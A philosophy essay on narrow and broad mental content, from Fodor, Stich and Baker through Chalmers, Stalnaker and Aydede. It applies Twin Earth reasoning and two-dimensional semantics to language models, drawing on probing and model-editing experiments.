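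Stich pointed out that one could get round the test by redescribing the thought. If water happens to be George Bush's favourite drink, it is not a conceptual truth that thoughts about Bush's favourite drink lead to drilling for water. Fodor added a condition to exclude such cases.

Baker's counterexample uses the word "jade", which in English covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Baker imagines another community where the word covers only jadeite. Two duplicates, one from each community, appear on matching quiz shows. Each has to identify a piece of nephrite, and each says, "The stone is jade." The English speaker wins the prize and the other contestant loses. Their beliefs differ only in broad content, but it is not a conceptual truth that a belief with a particular truth condition wins a prize, so broad content passes Fodor's test.

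Baker also finds a contradiction in Fodor's position. He had said that causal powers depend only on a thing's microscopic structure, that being a planet is a causal power, and that two rocks with the same structure could differ in whether they are planets. These claims can't all be true. The second premise of the original argument was the first of them, so once Fodor allowed for planets he had to give it up or explain why minds are a special case. (He later abandoned the idea that psychology needs narrow content, partly for other reasons.)

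### Would the twins ever act differently?

Gaukroger (2016), in *Why Broad Content Can't Influence Behaviour*, defends a simpler version of Fodor's argument that doesn't rely on a theory of how sciences classify things. The test is whether a thinker's behaviour ever changes when only the thinker's history and surroundings vary and everything intrinsic to the thinker stays the same. If it never does, broad content cannot influence behaviour.

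Oscar drinks H2O and his double drinks XYZ, but Gaukroger attributes this apparent difference in behaviour to where the two men are. If we secretly switched them, each would drink what the other used to drink.

In a subtler case from Burge, both men are on a spaceship that carries equal amounts of the two liquids, and Chloe knows which planet each man comes from. When Oscar asks for "water" she brings him H2O, and when his double makes the same sounds she brings him XYZ. The men are in the same place but their requests have different effects. Gaukroger points out that Chloe is acting on her own beliefs about the two men, formed by observing where they lived. If they changed places without her noticing, she would bring each of them the wrong liquid. And if she were prejudiced against people from Twin Earth and punched Oscar's double for asking, it would be absurd to count getting punched among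 the causal powers of thoughts about XYZ.

The same reply seems to work against Baker's quiz show. The audience cheers because the judges know how people in that community use "jade". If the producers secretly swapped the contestants, the prize would go to the wrong one. Baker answers that the swapped English speaker's answer would still be correct, even if nobody recognised it. That may be true, but an unrecognised correct answer doesn't make anyone cheer, so it is strange to count it as an effect.

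Thoughts that involve "this" or "here" are harder to test. Two men with matching mental states each think "my cat is in this room", and they search different rooms. Nobody can vary which room such a thought is about without changing the thinker's context. Gaukroger admits that the test doesn't apply to these thoughts, but notes that externalists about "water" rely on a thinker's history, which the test can vary.

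Another objection, from Fred Adams, is that intentional behaviour includes the intention behind it, so the twins' behaviour differs whenever their intentions do. This ends in a stalemate because the two sides dispute whether the twins' intentions differ. Gaukroger argues from prediction instead. Suppose Oscar's double has been living on Earth since a secret switch. Someone who knows only his history will wrongly predict that he is about to drink XYZ, while someone who knows his intrinsic properties and current location will correctly predict that he will drink H2O.

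### What screens off what

In a separate argument, Chalmers (2002), in *The Components of Content*, distinguishes a thought's epistemic content, roughly how it divides up the ways the actual world might turn out to be, from its subjunctive content, which concerns counterfactual situations and is often broad. He holds that epistemic content guides reasoning and action, and that it screens off subjunctive content, meaning that once we hold epistemic content fixed, subjunctive content makes no further difference to how someone acts. The twins, for example, differ in subjunctive content but share their epistemic content, and they act alike. But two beliefs about the same individual can lead to different actions if they differ in epistemic content. If I believe that I am in danger, I will take evasive action. If I believe only that a certain person is in danger, without realising that I am that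 person, I may do nothing.

The second half of this argument is strong, because it shows that knowing whom a belief is about is not enough to predict what the believer will do. The first half proves less than it seems to. The twins share their epistemic content, but they also share everything else inside them. Write B for a thinker's complete brain state, S for subjunctive content and E for epistemic content. The Twin Earth case supports

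P(action | B, S) = P(action | B),

but by the same reasoning

P(action | B, E) = P(action | B).

Once we know the whole brain state, epistemic content makes no further difference either. To show that epistemic content itself matters, Chalmers would need cases where thinkers with different brain states share the same epistemic content and act alike because of it.

### Stich's challenge

In 1978 Stephen Stich argued, from much the same starting point as Fodor, that a psychological explanation should mention only what duplicates share. But he drew the opposite conclusion, that a scientific psychology should do without content. On his view, the mind is a kind of computer that manipulates internal symbols according to their form, and psychologists can describe what it does without saying what the symbols mean.

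Stich (2011), in *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, grants that narrow content might exist and asks what use it would be. His alternative is "fat syntax", which groups internal states by their patterns of causal connection with stimuli, behaviour and other states. Fat syntax depends only on what is inside the thinker, so duplicates share it, but it draws finer distinctions than narrow content. If a trusted friend tells both Stich and Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, that there is a fat cat in the room, both come to believe it, and their beliefs have the same narrow content. However, many sights and sounds would have produced this belief in Stich but not in Keller. Stich concludes that psychologists who sorted states by narrow content could not state many true generalisations about how minds work.

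The case could also support content. If the cat was about to knock over a vase, Stich and Keller might both ask someone to move it, and their shared belief would explain both requests. Fat syntax puts the two beliefs in different categories, so the requests need separate explanations. Which grouping is better depends on whether we want to explain how people form a belief or what they do once they have it.

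Stich did not expect his syntactic account to fit neural networks well, since they don't obviously contain sentence-like symbols. But his challenge doesn't depend on symbols. We could explain a network's output by describing rows of activations and the operations that transform them, without saying what any of them represent.

### Intervening on a network

Gaukroger's test is imaginary for people, but engineers can carry out much of it on a language model. Holding the architecture and code fixed, the model's probabilities for the next token are

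p = f(w, x),

where w is the weights and x is the input. Training affects p only by affecting w. If someone secretly exchanged the Earth network for its Twin Earth duplicate, every prompt would produce the same probabilities as before, apart from rounding. So the part of Fodor's argument that philosophers contest most is nearly trivial for a model's outputs. What remains doubtful is the first premise, that the states cause the outputs by virtue of having content. The equation doesn't mention content of any kind.

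Researchers look for evidence about this by changing a network's activations and observing the result. In a 2023 experiment that Chalmers discusses, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello. They then used probes, small programs trained to read information from activations, to tell which squares held black or white tiles. A probe may pick up a correlation that the network never uses, so they also tested the effect of changing the activations. When they changed the pattern for a black tile on one square into the pattern for a white tile, the network chose moves that suited the altered board. Someone who thinks the pattern represents a white tile can predict this from the rules of Othello. Without any interpretation, they would have to trace the calculation through the network for each board.

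A 2022 experiment had a more mixed result. Kevin Meng and colleagues gave the language model GPT-J the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it normally completed with "Paris". They corrupted the activations for the tower's name so that the model stopped answering correctly, then restored the original activations in one place at a time. Restoring certain activations in a middle layer was especially effective at bringing "Paris" back. They then altered that layer so that the model answered "Rome", and it also began to advise people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. We would expect this if the model now represented the tower as being in Rome. But when later researchers prompted the edited model with "Rome has a tower called", it did not answer "Eiffel Tower". Someone who had attributed the belief to the model would have predicted the wrong answer. A description of which words trigger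 the altered state, and which words follow, fits both results.

Recent interventions also give mixed evidence. The effects of the direction Hewitt trained changed with its strength, so no single label would have predicted them all. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues found that a model can work without most of its neuron activations, but this could be true even if none of them meant anything. They also successfully used short descriptions to predict when neurons fire. This is better evidence for content, although it concerns what activates a neuron rather than the neuron's effects.

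### Attributing beliefs and goals to a model

To explain an action in the way Fodor had in mind, we need to find the system's propositional attitudes, such as believing that something is so or wanting it to be so. Chalmers calls this project propositional interpretability. Labelling neurons with concepts is not enough. If we found the concepts "kill" and "humans" active in a model, we would not know whether it was representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even if we knew the whole proposition, we would still have to find out whether the model treated it as a goal, a belief or a supposition.

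Chalmers proposes that researchers try to build a "thought logger", a program that lists a system's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement with a probability of 0.8 that moving the queen to a certain square will win, and then the goal of making that move. The log would explain the move because a system that has a goal tends to do what it believes will achieve it. Chalmers thinks this principle is part of what it is to have beliefs and desires, so a network whose states did not fit it even roughly would not have them. He allows for simpler attitudes that don't require a mind, and suggests that even a thermostat represents the temperature and has the goal of changing it.

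No existing method produces anything close to a full log. The method used in the Eiffel Tower experiment tests one fact at a time, and probes need examples for which the researchers already know the truth. Both reveal belief-like states more readily than goals. Models' written reasoning comes in whole sentences, but it is often an inaccurate or incomplete account of the process that produced the answer.

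Chalmers considers the objection that a complete account of the algorithm would make appeals to content unnecessary. He accepts that such an account will often predict a system's actions better, but replies that people would struggle to understand it, that it would not give the system's reasons, and that it would miss generalisations. The last point is the real answer to Stich. Suppose one model reads that its user is a child, another sees the child through a camera, and both then simplify their answers. The two models process their inputs very differently, but someone who wants to predict how they will treat the user has good reason to put their states in one category. Whether actual models have states this uniform in their effects is an empirical question, and the edited GPT-J is a reason not to assume that they do.

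### Explaining success

Content also helps explain why behaviour succeeds or fails, which uninterpreted structure can't easily do. A traveller who follows the edited model's advice will arrive in Rome and find no Eiffel Tower. A list of activations explains why the model printed "Rome", but to explain why the advice failed we have to compare what the model represented with where the tower is. Egan makes a similar point about vision. We expect a theory of vision to help explain how seeing contributes to success, which requires relating the mechanism to its environment.

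Explanations of success seem to need facts about the model's present surroundings rather than broad content. Suppose that on another planet, the tower that people call "the Eiffel Tower" stands in a city that they call "Rome", and engineers there happen to train a network with exactly the same weights as the edited model. If externalists are right, this network has a true belief about its home planet's tower. But if the network is brought to Earth and a tourist consults it, the tourist will go to the wrong city, as the first traveller did. To predict this, we need to know what the weights contribute and where the tourist is, and we would be misled if we relied on the truth of the network's broad belief.

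History matters when we ask why most models so often give good advice. Part of the answer is that people who lived in this world and knew a good deal about it wrote the training text. Egan concludes that psychologists can classify states narrowly or broadly, depending on what they are trying to explain. Carruthers, in *Content for psychology*, argues that the case for broad content in psychology is weak, though broad content suits some everyday purposes. A network's training history explains how it got its weights, and the weights, the input and the present surroundings explain what happens next. But the explanation of the tourist's failure also assumes that the same internal state can be right in one place and wrong in another. A defender of narrow content therefore has to say how a state that duplicates share could, together with its surroundings, determine what it takes for the state to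 be right.

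## Narrow content as a function from contexts to truth conditions

A state that can be right in one place and wrong in another is much like a sentence containing "I". If Anand, a former world chess champion, and the tennis player Serena Williams both said "I am a chess player", each would be talking about a different person, but the sentence would have the same stable meaning, which any English speaker knows. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Two-Dimensional Semantics* explains the usual treatment, in which the context of use determines whom "I" refers to and the circumstances of evaluation determine whether that person plays chess. The philosopher David Kaplan called the stable meaning the sentence's character and treated it as a function from each context to what the sentence expresses there.

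Stephen White in 1982 and Fodor in 1987 proposed something similar for thoughts in general, including thoughts with no obvious "I" or "now" in them. On this view, narrow content is whatever, given a context, yields a broad content. If n is the narrow content of a thought and c is a context, then

n(c) = the broad content that the thought has in c.

The thought's broad content determines its truth conditions, which are how the world would have to be for it to be true. When Oscar thinks that water is wet, the value of n for Earth is that H2O is wet. When his double has the matching thought, the value of the same n for Twin Earth is that XYZ is wet.

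Fodor argued that the twins must share this function because they match neurologically. Short of a miracle, if Oscar had been in his double's context, his thoughts would have been about whatever his double's thoughts are about. Stich recounts that Fodor also offered a simpler picture, in which narrow content is what remains when we subtract from the broad content whatever in the environment "anchors" it to H2O. Fodor warned against taking the subtraction literally, because the function isn't a part of the broad content. Two thoughts have the same narrow content only if they would have the same broad content as each other in every context.

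### Training and deployment

A context has to include more than the thinker's present surroundings. If someone moved Oscar to Twin Earth overnight, he would still be thinking about H2O the next morning, and would probably mistake XYZ for it. What matters here is where he acquired the thought. White therefore distinguished contexts of acquisition from contexts of occurrence. His "partial character" is a function that takes a context of acquisition, a, and yields a second function, which takes a context of occurrence, o, and yields a broad content:

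p(a)(o) = the broad content of a thought acquired in a and occurring in o.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we get a function like Fodor's by letting a single context, c, cover both the thinker's history and current situation.

For a language model, the context of acquisition is mostly training, and the context of occurrence is deployment. The two are easier to separate in a model than in a person. Many philosophers think that if Oscar stayed on Twin Earth for years, his "water" thoughts would gradually come to be about XYZ, because he would keep learning from the liquid around him. A model with frozen weights would not learn this way, however long it ran there.

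The match isn't perfect, because a model can also acquire a name in the middle of a conversation. If a user types "my dog is called Biscuit", the model's later states concern that dog because of the prompt, not its training. The conversation is both a context of acquisition for the name and a context of occurrence. Fodor's single, inclusive context makes it unnecessary to separate the two.

### Two towns, one prompt

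Suppose a user in the town of Ardley types "Our mayor, Kit Lee, used to be a teacher. Please write a short welcome for a school visit." A user in Benfold, whose mayor is a different person also called Kit Lee, sends the same prompt to another copy of the model. The prompt doesn't mention a town, and neither copy receives any other input. Apart from rounding differences, the two copies go through identical states and write the same welcome.

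Suppose also that some of the model's activations amount to a judgement that the mayor used to be a teacher. This judgement is presumably about Ardley's mayor in Ardley and Benfold's mayor in Benfold. The copies then share every internal state but differ in broad content.

We can see what they have in common by comparing three possible contexts. In context 1, the user lives in Ardley, and only Ardley's Lee used to teach. In context 2, the user lives in Benfold, and only Benfold's Lee used to teach. In context 3, the user lives in Ardley, and neither Lee ever taught. Each context belongs to a possible world, so we can ask whether the judgement in one context is true of the world of another.

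| Context of the judgement | World 1: only Ardley's Lee taught | World 2: only Benfold's Lee taught | World 3: neither taught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: user in Ardley, in world 1 | **true** | false | false |
| 2: user in Benfold, in world 2 | false | **true** | false |
| 3: user in Ardley, in world 3 | true | false | **false** |

Each row is a broad content. In the first row, the content is that Ardley's Lee used to teach, which is true in world 1 and false in the others. In the second, it is that Benfold's Lee used to teach. The third row matches the first because the user again lives in Ardley and the judgement is about the same person. In context 3, however, the judgement is false. A table that covered every possible context and world would represent the whole function, and so the narrow content.

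The usual complaint is that such a function is neither true nor false. Suppose Lake Superior is full of XYZ, and Oscar and his double each think "Lake Superior is full of water". Oscar is wrong and his double is right, yet their narrow content is the same. So we can know the narrow content and all the facts about the lake without knowing whether the thought is true. In the same way, the first two rows of the table differ at world 1. Fodor accepted this, saying that narrow content "is semantically evaluable relative to a context" and not otherwise. This is a serious concession, because a content is supposed to be right or wrong.

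One reply is to look only at the bold entries, where we evaluate each judgement in the world of its own context. These are true, true and false, and they represent what Stalnaker called the diagonal proposition. It is true in a context if the judgement's broad content in that context is true there. In the example, it amounts to the claim that the user's mayor, who is called Kit Lee, used to teach. No row expresses this claim, and the diagonal also fits the model's state better than any row does, because nothing inside the model favours Ardley over Benfold.

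A context has to be a centred world, which is a world with an individual and a time marked in it, because the two real users live in the same world. If that world is world 1, the Ardley user's copy makes a true judgement and the Benfold user's copy makes a false one, so the diagonal proposition is true at one centre in world 1 and false at another.

Stalnaker devised the diagonal to explain how people can learn something from a sentence that could not have been false. In his *Assertion Revisited*, Daniels tells O'Leary that Hesperus is Phosphorus. On Kripke's theory both names refer to Venus in every world, so the sentence is true in every world. But O'Leary thinks he may be in a world where people gave the two names to two different bodies. In that world the sentence would mean that two distinct things are one, which is false in every world. These truth values form a two-by-two table, with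 one row for what the sentence means in each of the two worlds. Neither row distinguishes the actual world from the one O'Leary thinks he may be in. The diagonal does, because it is true in the actual world and false in the other, and this is what Daniels wanted to tell him.

It is less clear that anyone has adopted diagonals as a general theory of narrow content, although some philosophers have read Brian Loar and the early Chalmers that way. The closest example may be *The Two-Dimensional Content of Consciousness* (Prosser 2007), which links what a conscious experience is like to a content equivalent to Stalnaker's diagonal.

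A diagonal has a value only in contexts that contain the thought in question. Suppose that a prompt leads a model to judge that language models exist. Every context in which this judgement occurs contains a language model, so its diagonal is never false, just like the diagonal of a truth of arithmetic. But the judgement rules out a world with no language models. Chalmers makes the same point about the thought that someone is thinking, which ought to be false in a world without thinkers. His epistemic intensions avoid the problem because they depend on what one could conclude a priori from supposing that a scenario is actual, whether or not the thought occurs in that scenario.

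### When the training differs

In the mayor example the two copies had the same training. The Earth and Twin Earth networks have the same weights but acquired them from texts about different liquids. Suppose that a user on each planet types "The bottle on my desk is full of water", and that either network might be serving either user. If Putnam's verdict carries over to networks, there are four broad contents:

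| | User on Earth | User on Twin Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on Earth | The Earth bottle is full of H2O | The Twin Earth bottle is full of H2O |
| Network trained on Twin Earth | The Earth bottle is full of XYZ | The Twin Earth bottle is full of XYZ |

Moving along a row changes the context of occurrence, and therefore which bottle the judgement is about. Moving down a column changes the context of acquisition, and therefore which liquid the bottle must hold for the judgement to be true. If each user's bottle holds the local liquid, the judgement is true when a network serves users on the planet where engineers trained it, and false otherwise.

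An externalist could dispute two of these entries. When the Earth network reads a message from Twin Earth, it might defer to its user, who means XYZ by "water". Its judgement would then be about XYZ despite its training. The mapping account can't settle this, because it takes the broad contents as given. A different theory of broad content would give different entries and therefore a different function.

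Some externalists would accept everything about the mayors and still deny that the Earth and Twin Earth networks share a content. Sawyer explains why with an example in which Alfred points at a zebra called Zed and thinks "that is a zebra". If he had pointed at Dez, a disguised donkey, he would have had a false belief about a different animal. On Burge's analysis, Alfred would have applied the same incomplete content, "that is a zebra", to either animal, so the change of animal shows very little about his mind. But Burge doesn't think "water" works like "that". He thinks Oscar and his double have different concepts, and that no common content remains once we set the difference aside. Sawyer objects that when philosophers extend the function idea to thoughts without indexicals, the result does not represent anything.

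McClamrock (1984), in *Intentionality and Cognitivism*, argues against Burge that words for natural kinds don't need fundamentally different treatment from "I" and "now". Putnam's story about pointing at a sample partly supports this. The rule "whatever is the same liquid as this" would pick out H2O for Oscar and XYZ for his double. It would also explain why moving Oscar doesn't immediately change what he thinks about, since the sample comes from the place where he learned the word. But it is unclear whether Oscar follows any such rule. Every competent speaker can explain how "I" works, but few could say how "water" got its extension. If Oscar's use of the word is not sensitive to the rule in some way, the rule is a philosopher's summary of the facts about reference, and Sawyer is right that Oscar doesn't represent it.

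### Putting the content into words

Neither "Water is wet" nor "XYZ is wet" expresses what Oscar and his double both think, because the double has no thoughts about H2O and Oscar has none about XYZ. Fodor admitted that narrow content seems "radically inexpressible", but suggested that we could still "sneak up on" it by mentioning the English sentence that goes with it. The shared content is easier to express in the mayor example, where "the user's mayor" comes close to what the two copies share. But if Burge is right about words such as "arthritis" and "sofa", then "mayor" and "teacher" may have broad meanings too.

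Valerie Walker and Stich each proposed adding brackets to English to express narrow content. In Stich's version, a state has the narrow content [water is wet] if it has the broad content that water is wet, or if it is the matching state in a duplicate of someone whose state has that broad content. Oscar's thought has this narrow content because its broad content is that water is wet, and his double's thought has it because the double is a duplicate of Oscar. Stich concluded that Fodor did not need to worry about inexpressibility.

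The device can give a single belief more than one bracketed content, which Stich illustrates with two duplicates called Sam. In the south of a certain country, pots are made of aluminium. In the north they are made of molybdenum, which northerners call "aluminum". Each Sam says "Pots are typically made of aluminum" and knows little else about the metal. Southern Sam's belief is about aluminium and Northern Sam's is about molybdenum, but because the men are duplicates, each belief has both bracketed contents. A northern expert who can tell the metals apart by sight and touch also believes that pots are made of molybdenum. But an exact duplicate of the expert in the south would find the local pots baffling and would probably not believe that they were made of aluminium, so the expert's belief has only the bracketed content about molybdenum.

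Roughly, a state has the bracketed content [p] if n(c) = p for at least one context c. A bracket is a convenient way to talk about a narrow content, but it doesn't identify one, because it gives only one value that the function can take and the narrow content is the whole function. Curtis Brown was therefore right to object that any two states with the same broad content would get the same bracket, however different they were inside. For example, someone who sat in Lee's classes in Ardley and a model that has just read the prompt would both have the content [Ardley's Lee used to teach]. If we moved the whole situation to Benfold, the model's state could stay exactly as it was and be about the other Lee, but the former pupil's memories of a particular face and voice would not fit the other Lee so easily.

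### What has to stay the same?

To work out the function, we have to ask what a thought would mean in other contexts. That requires knowing which contexts contain the same thought. Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker argued in 1999 that every plausible way of deciding this fails.

Suppose a thought is something like a sentence in the head, and we keep only the sentence's form the same. In some possible mental language, the form that Oscar uses for "water is wet" means that dogs have fur. The diagonal would then be true in a world that has furry dogs and nothing like water, which is not part of what Oscar thinks. Requiring the thought to keep its broad content excludes Oscar's double, who was supposed to share the narrow content. Requiring it to keep its narrow content gives the right answers, but we could apply that test only if we already knew the narrow content.

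Stalnaker uses diagonals in which meanings vary this freely to describe misunderstandings. In one of his examples, a policeman tells a driver that her licence requires glasses. "I've got contacts," she says, and the policeman replies that he doesn't care whom she knows. To describe what he took her to be saying, we have to consider worlds where her words mean something else. Even "7 + 5 = 12" then has a diagonal that is false in some worlds, since in base 8 the sentence would mean that seven plus five is ten. Stalnaker accepts this result because he never meant diagonals to capture a thinker's inner perspective, but it would be a serious problem for narrow content, which is meant to capture that perspective.

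Keeping only a pattern of activations the same is similarly not enough in a network. The same row of numbers might make "Paris" more likely in one network and "banana" more likely in another, because the later layers have different weights. We can avoid this by keeping everything intrinsic the same, including the weights, the code, the input and all the activations. This condition isn't circular, because we can state it without mentioning meaning, and the Twin Earth network satisfies it.

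However, *Some proposals for understanding narrow content* (2004) raises a dilemma about this step. If nothing inside the thinker may change from one context to another, only exact duplicates will share a narrow content. If other internal states may change, the thinkers who share a narrow content will have too little in common for it to explain what they do. The first option is acceptable to someone who only wants to know what duplicates share. But on that option, adding a comma to the Ardley prompt would give the model's judgement a different narrow content, because the activations would change slightly, even though nobody would act differently on the model's reply.

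A defender could answer that two systems share a narrow content if their functions have the same value in every context, whether or not the systems are duplicates. Kenneth Taylor suggested this kind of comparison in reply to Stich. Stich responded that he didn't know what it would mean to be in someone else's context. He asked whether being in Helen Keller's context, when they both believe that there is a cat in the room, would mean having her disabilities or her life history.

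The difficulty is even greater for networks. The starting weights, the training procedure and the training text together determine the final weights. Two networks with different final weights therefore can't share a complete context of acquisition, so we can't compare their functions on one. The best repair is to describe contexts more coarsely. For example, we could specify only what the writers of the text called "water" and let the rest of the text vary. Networks with different weights could then share contexts. But we would have to decide which features of a context matter, and that would probably require a theory of broad content.

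### What do the weights contribute?

The mapping account seems to give a quick answer to whether a network's weights could fix a meaning. Let w be the weights, x the prompt and c the context, with the architecture and code held constant. Suppose that some theory of broad content, B, tells us the content of the resulting judgement. Then

n(c) = B(w, x, c).

If we fix the weights w and the prompt x, only the context c can vary, so we have a function from contexts to broad contents. Any two copies with the same weights and prompt share this function. If we fix only the weights, we get a function that takes both a prompt and a context. The weights therefore determine which narrow content each prompt would produce, but the narrow content of the judgement about Kit Lee also depends on the prompt.

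The problem is that this works for any physical state, not just w and x. A column of mercury has a function from contexts to contents, because on some theory of content it might indicate 20 degrees on one scale and 68 on another. A stone has one too, whose value is "no content" in every context. The argument that duplicates share the function works for any theory B, including absurd ones. So the weights and the prompt do fix a function, but this gives us no reason to think that the function is a meaning the network has. *Some proposals for understanding narrow content* makes a related complaint about definitions that pick out a narrow state by way of a broad one. With such a definition, we know which thinkers are in the narrow state, but we are only guessing that what they have in common explains their behaviour.

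Stalnaker distinguishes Kaplan's character, which explains content, from diagonals, which are compiled from it. The rule that "I" refers to the speaker, together with the fact that Anand was speaking, explains why Anand's statement was about Anand. To construct a diagonal, we first find out, by whatever means, what content the sentence would have in each world, and then compile the results. The function n is trivial if it only compiles what B assigns. It would be a more interesting kind of content if the weights gave the network something like the rule for "I", so that the rule and the context together explained the broad content.

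The mayor example suggests what such a rule might consist of. The prompt contributes the name, the claim about teaching and the word "our". The weights contribute whatever leads the model to treat "our mayor" as the mayor of the user's town, connect the mayor with the school visit and write for the right occasion. We can check their contribution by changing only the weights. Suppose another network was trained on many articles about a third Kit Lee, the famous mayor of Oldport. Given the same prompt by the same Ardley user, it thanks Lee for coming from Oldport. Its judgement is plausibly about the Oldport mayor, and the difference in content comes from the weights.

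The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a further objection, that the mapping account provides no method for finding the function for a particular state. It adds that only functions a mind could somehow implement are of interest, which suggests that the algorithm is what really matters, not the function. We have a network's complete algorithm, but it is for predicting the next token. The user's town is not among its inputs, so the network can't be computing which mayor its judgement is about.

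The demand for an algorithm is too strong if taken strictly, because people don't meet it either. Anand doesn't need to work out who he is to refer to himself. But a person who understands "I am a chess player" can say whether it would be true, given a description of who is speaking and who plays chess. We could require the same ability of a model. Suppose the Ardley user adds "I live in Ardley" and pastes in two news reports, one saying that Ardley's mayor taught chemistry and the other that Benfold's mayor taught French. The model should put chemistry in the welcome. If the user had written "I live in Benfold" instead, the model should have put French. A model that did this reliably across many conversations would be using information about its context in the way the function requires. This ability would depend on the model's weights, and a stone doesn't have it.

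The water example is harder to test. We could tell a model that the liquid in the lakes has turned out to be XYZ, and always was, and ask whether water is XYZ. But a large model was almost certainly trained on discussions of Twin Earth, so it might repeat what philosophers say about the case. A better test would introduce an invented substance in the prompt through a few samples and reveal its chemistry later. Even then, we would be testing a word that the model learned in the conversation rather than in training.

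There is also a limit to what any test of this kind could show. McClamrock reports an example of Georges Rey's, in which a computer goes through exactly the same states on two days. On Wednesday its users interpret the punched cards as being about arms talks, and on Thursday other users interpret the same cards as being about a game of chess. That machine's narrow content seems to be neutral between missiles and chess pieces. A language model's training text is vastly longer, and it is hard to imagine a second subject that would fit every sentence about mayors, schools and elections. But Putnam argued that if we may assign any properties we like to the words of a theory, we can make it come out true in any world with enough things in it. More text doesn't help, because we can reinterpret the additional sentences too, along with the model's answers to all our tests. Stalnaker describes David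 Lewis's remedy, which is to allow only interpretations that use fairly natural properties, such as being a liquid, rather than arbitrary collections of things. With that restriction, the weights may rule out a great many contexts. But the restriction would have to come from the theory of content, since the same weights would fit the bizarre interpretations equally well.

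## Why Fodor gave up narrow content

Fodor helped devise the mapping account, but by 1994 he thought psychology probably needed only broad content. He explained why in *The Elm and the Expert*.

### Three views in conflict

According to Lee's (1995) *Review of Jerry Fodor (1994), "The Elm and the Expert"*, Fodor held three views that are hard to combine: that psychological explanations appeal to the content of people's beliefs and desires, that this content comes from the information mental symbols carry about the world, and that psychological laws hold because the brain carries out computations. Bilgrami (1998) explains in *Reference and Naturalism* that, on the basic idea of information, a symbol carries information about horses if horses cause it to occur and would also do so in other circumstances. Fodor refined this idea to allow for mistakes.

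On this theory, content is a relation between a symbol and things outside the head. But a computation responds only to the form of its symbols, which is internal. *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation* (Brook and Stainton, 1997) reconstructs the difficulty by arguing that if computations carry out psychological laws about content, then being in a certain computational state ought to be sufficient for having a certain content. But no internal state is sufficient for being related to something external. Fodor joked that such a guarantee would be like being sure to have siblings because you have ears.

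Fodor answered that sufficiency is too strong a requirement. Computational states and contents only have to go together reliably, and only in worlds with laws of nature like ours. A forged dollar bill can look perfect, but shopkeepers can still judge bills by how they look because the police catch most forgers. Similarly, psychological laws hold only "ceteris paribus", or other things being equal, so they can have exceptions as long as these are rare and follow no pattern.

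Two kinds of case are a problem even for this weaker link. Twins seem to share a computational state but differ in its content, and people who can't tell elms from beeches seem to be in the same computational state whichever tree they are thinking about. In a Frege case, like that of Hesperus and Phosphorus, two different computational states have the same content.

### Twins under our laws of nature

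Fodor replied that Twin Earth is impossible under our laws of nature, which do not allow a liquid that differs from water in composition but is otherwise just like it. Psychologists therefore need not account for such a case. He admitted that other twin cases do occur, and gave jade as an example. A psychology of broad content would miss any generalisation that covered both twins in such a case. But in a passage quoted in *Pure Informational Semantics and the Narrow/Broad Dichotomy* (Aydede 1997), Fodor thought it reasonable to treat these cases as accidents and "regard the missed generalizations as spurious".

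Aydede objects that Fodor's own theory doesn't give such twins different contents. Suppose that XYZ is possible, and that two communities without modern chemistry live in parts of a forest with no route between them. Smith's community has only H2O, and his double's has only XYZ. According to Fodor, what a symbol means depends on what would cause it, even if nothing of that kind has ever caused it. This is how he explained thoughts about unicorns. Smith would apply "water" to XYZ if he came across any, and his double would apply it to H2O. The theory therefore seems to give both men's symbols the same content, "H2O or XYZ".

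Fodor tried two solutions. The first was to count only encounters that could really happen, so XYZ has no bearing on what Smith means if he couldn't reach any in his lifetime. Aydede replies that nobody could really encounter a unicorn either, and that what people can reach depends on things like local taboos and available transport. Fodor's second suggestion was that Smith uses "water" for a single kind of stuff, so he is disposed to apply it to XYZ only because he is disposed to apply it to H2O. The supposed evidence is that he would stop applying it to XYZ if he could tell the two apart. But by then he would have learned some chemistry and his dispositions would have changed, so this doesn't show how his present dispositions depend on one another.

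If Aydede is right, the broad content in Fodor's new theory is nearly equivalent to his old narrow content, because it depends on dispositions that twins share. Brook and Stainton reach a similar conclusion by distinguishing two versions of the theory. The twins' contents differ if content depends on what actually caused a thought, but not if it depends on what would cause one. Fodor preferred the second version, which he discussed in connection with Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of the philosopher Donald Davidson that springs into existence in a swamp. Fodor thought that Swampman would have thoughts about water at once, despite having no history, which is close to what an internalist would want.

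### Experts as instruments

Fodor could not deny that some people confuse elms with beeches, since he did so himself. According to Lee, he compared asking an expert to performing an experiment. Someone who wants to know whether a tree is an elm can ask a botanist, which is a good way to make sure they believe it is an elm only if it is one. On this view, Putnam mistakenly treated deference to experts as part of what gives "elm" its meaning, when it is only a way of finding out about trees.

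This makes the botanist part of the mechanism that connects a thinker's symbol with elms, and Aydede considers that extension of the theory untenable. One difficulty is that a botanist, unlike most instruments, has to understand the question. If botanists in another country called beeches "elms", a duplicate of Fodor who consulted them would apply the word to beeches, much as in Burge's arthritis case. The laws of nature don't rule this out, because people can give trees any names they like.

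In *Twenty-First Excursus*, Chalmers distinguishes such cases from the original Twin Earth. He calls an expression "Twin-Earthable" if someone could use it without deferring to anyone and still have a twin whose matching use had a different extension. "Water" meets this condition but "zero" does not, so twins' uses of "zero" could differ in extension only through deference. Fodor's point about chemistry therefore does not address "zero" or Burge's "arthritis".

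### Oedipus as an exception

Oedipus wanted not to marry his mother and believed he could avoid it, but he married Jocasta, who was his mother. Aydede and Robbins (2001), in *Are Frege Cases Exceptions to Intentional Generalizations?*, compare this case with a typical psychological law: other things being equal, people who want something and believe they can bring it about will try to do so. If the law concerns only broad content, it makes no difference whether Oedipus thinks of the woman as Jocasta or as his mother, so he seems to be a counterexample.

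Fodor replied that Oedipus was merely an exception, and that what happened to him was "exceptional enough to write a play about". On Fodor's account, Oedipus's two ways of thinking about Jocasta were different sentences in his mental language with the same content. Fodor also argued that any psychology has to treat such cases as aberrations, because learning more facts would not normally change what rational people do. He derived this from three claims: that you can't choose A over B unless you believe you would still prefer A if you knew all the facts, that an action succeeds only by accident unless the beliefs behind it are true, and that no psychology can regard the normal success of rational action as an accident.

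Aydede and Robbins reject the claim about choice. Suppose a shopper has a potentially fatal mint allergy and is also watching her cholesterol. The orange sweets contain cholesterol but no mint. The green ones probably contain neither, but there is a one in ten chance that they contain mint. She should buy the orange ones, even though she expects that she would choose the green ones if she knew what was in them.

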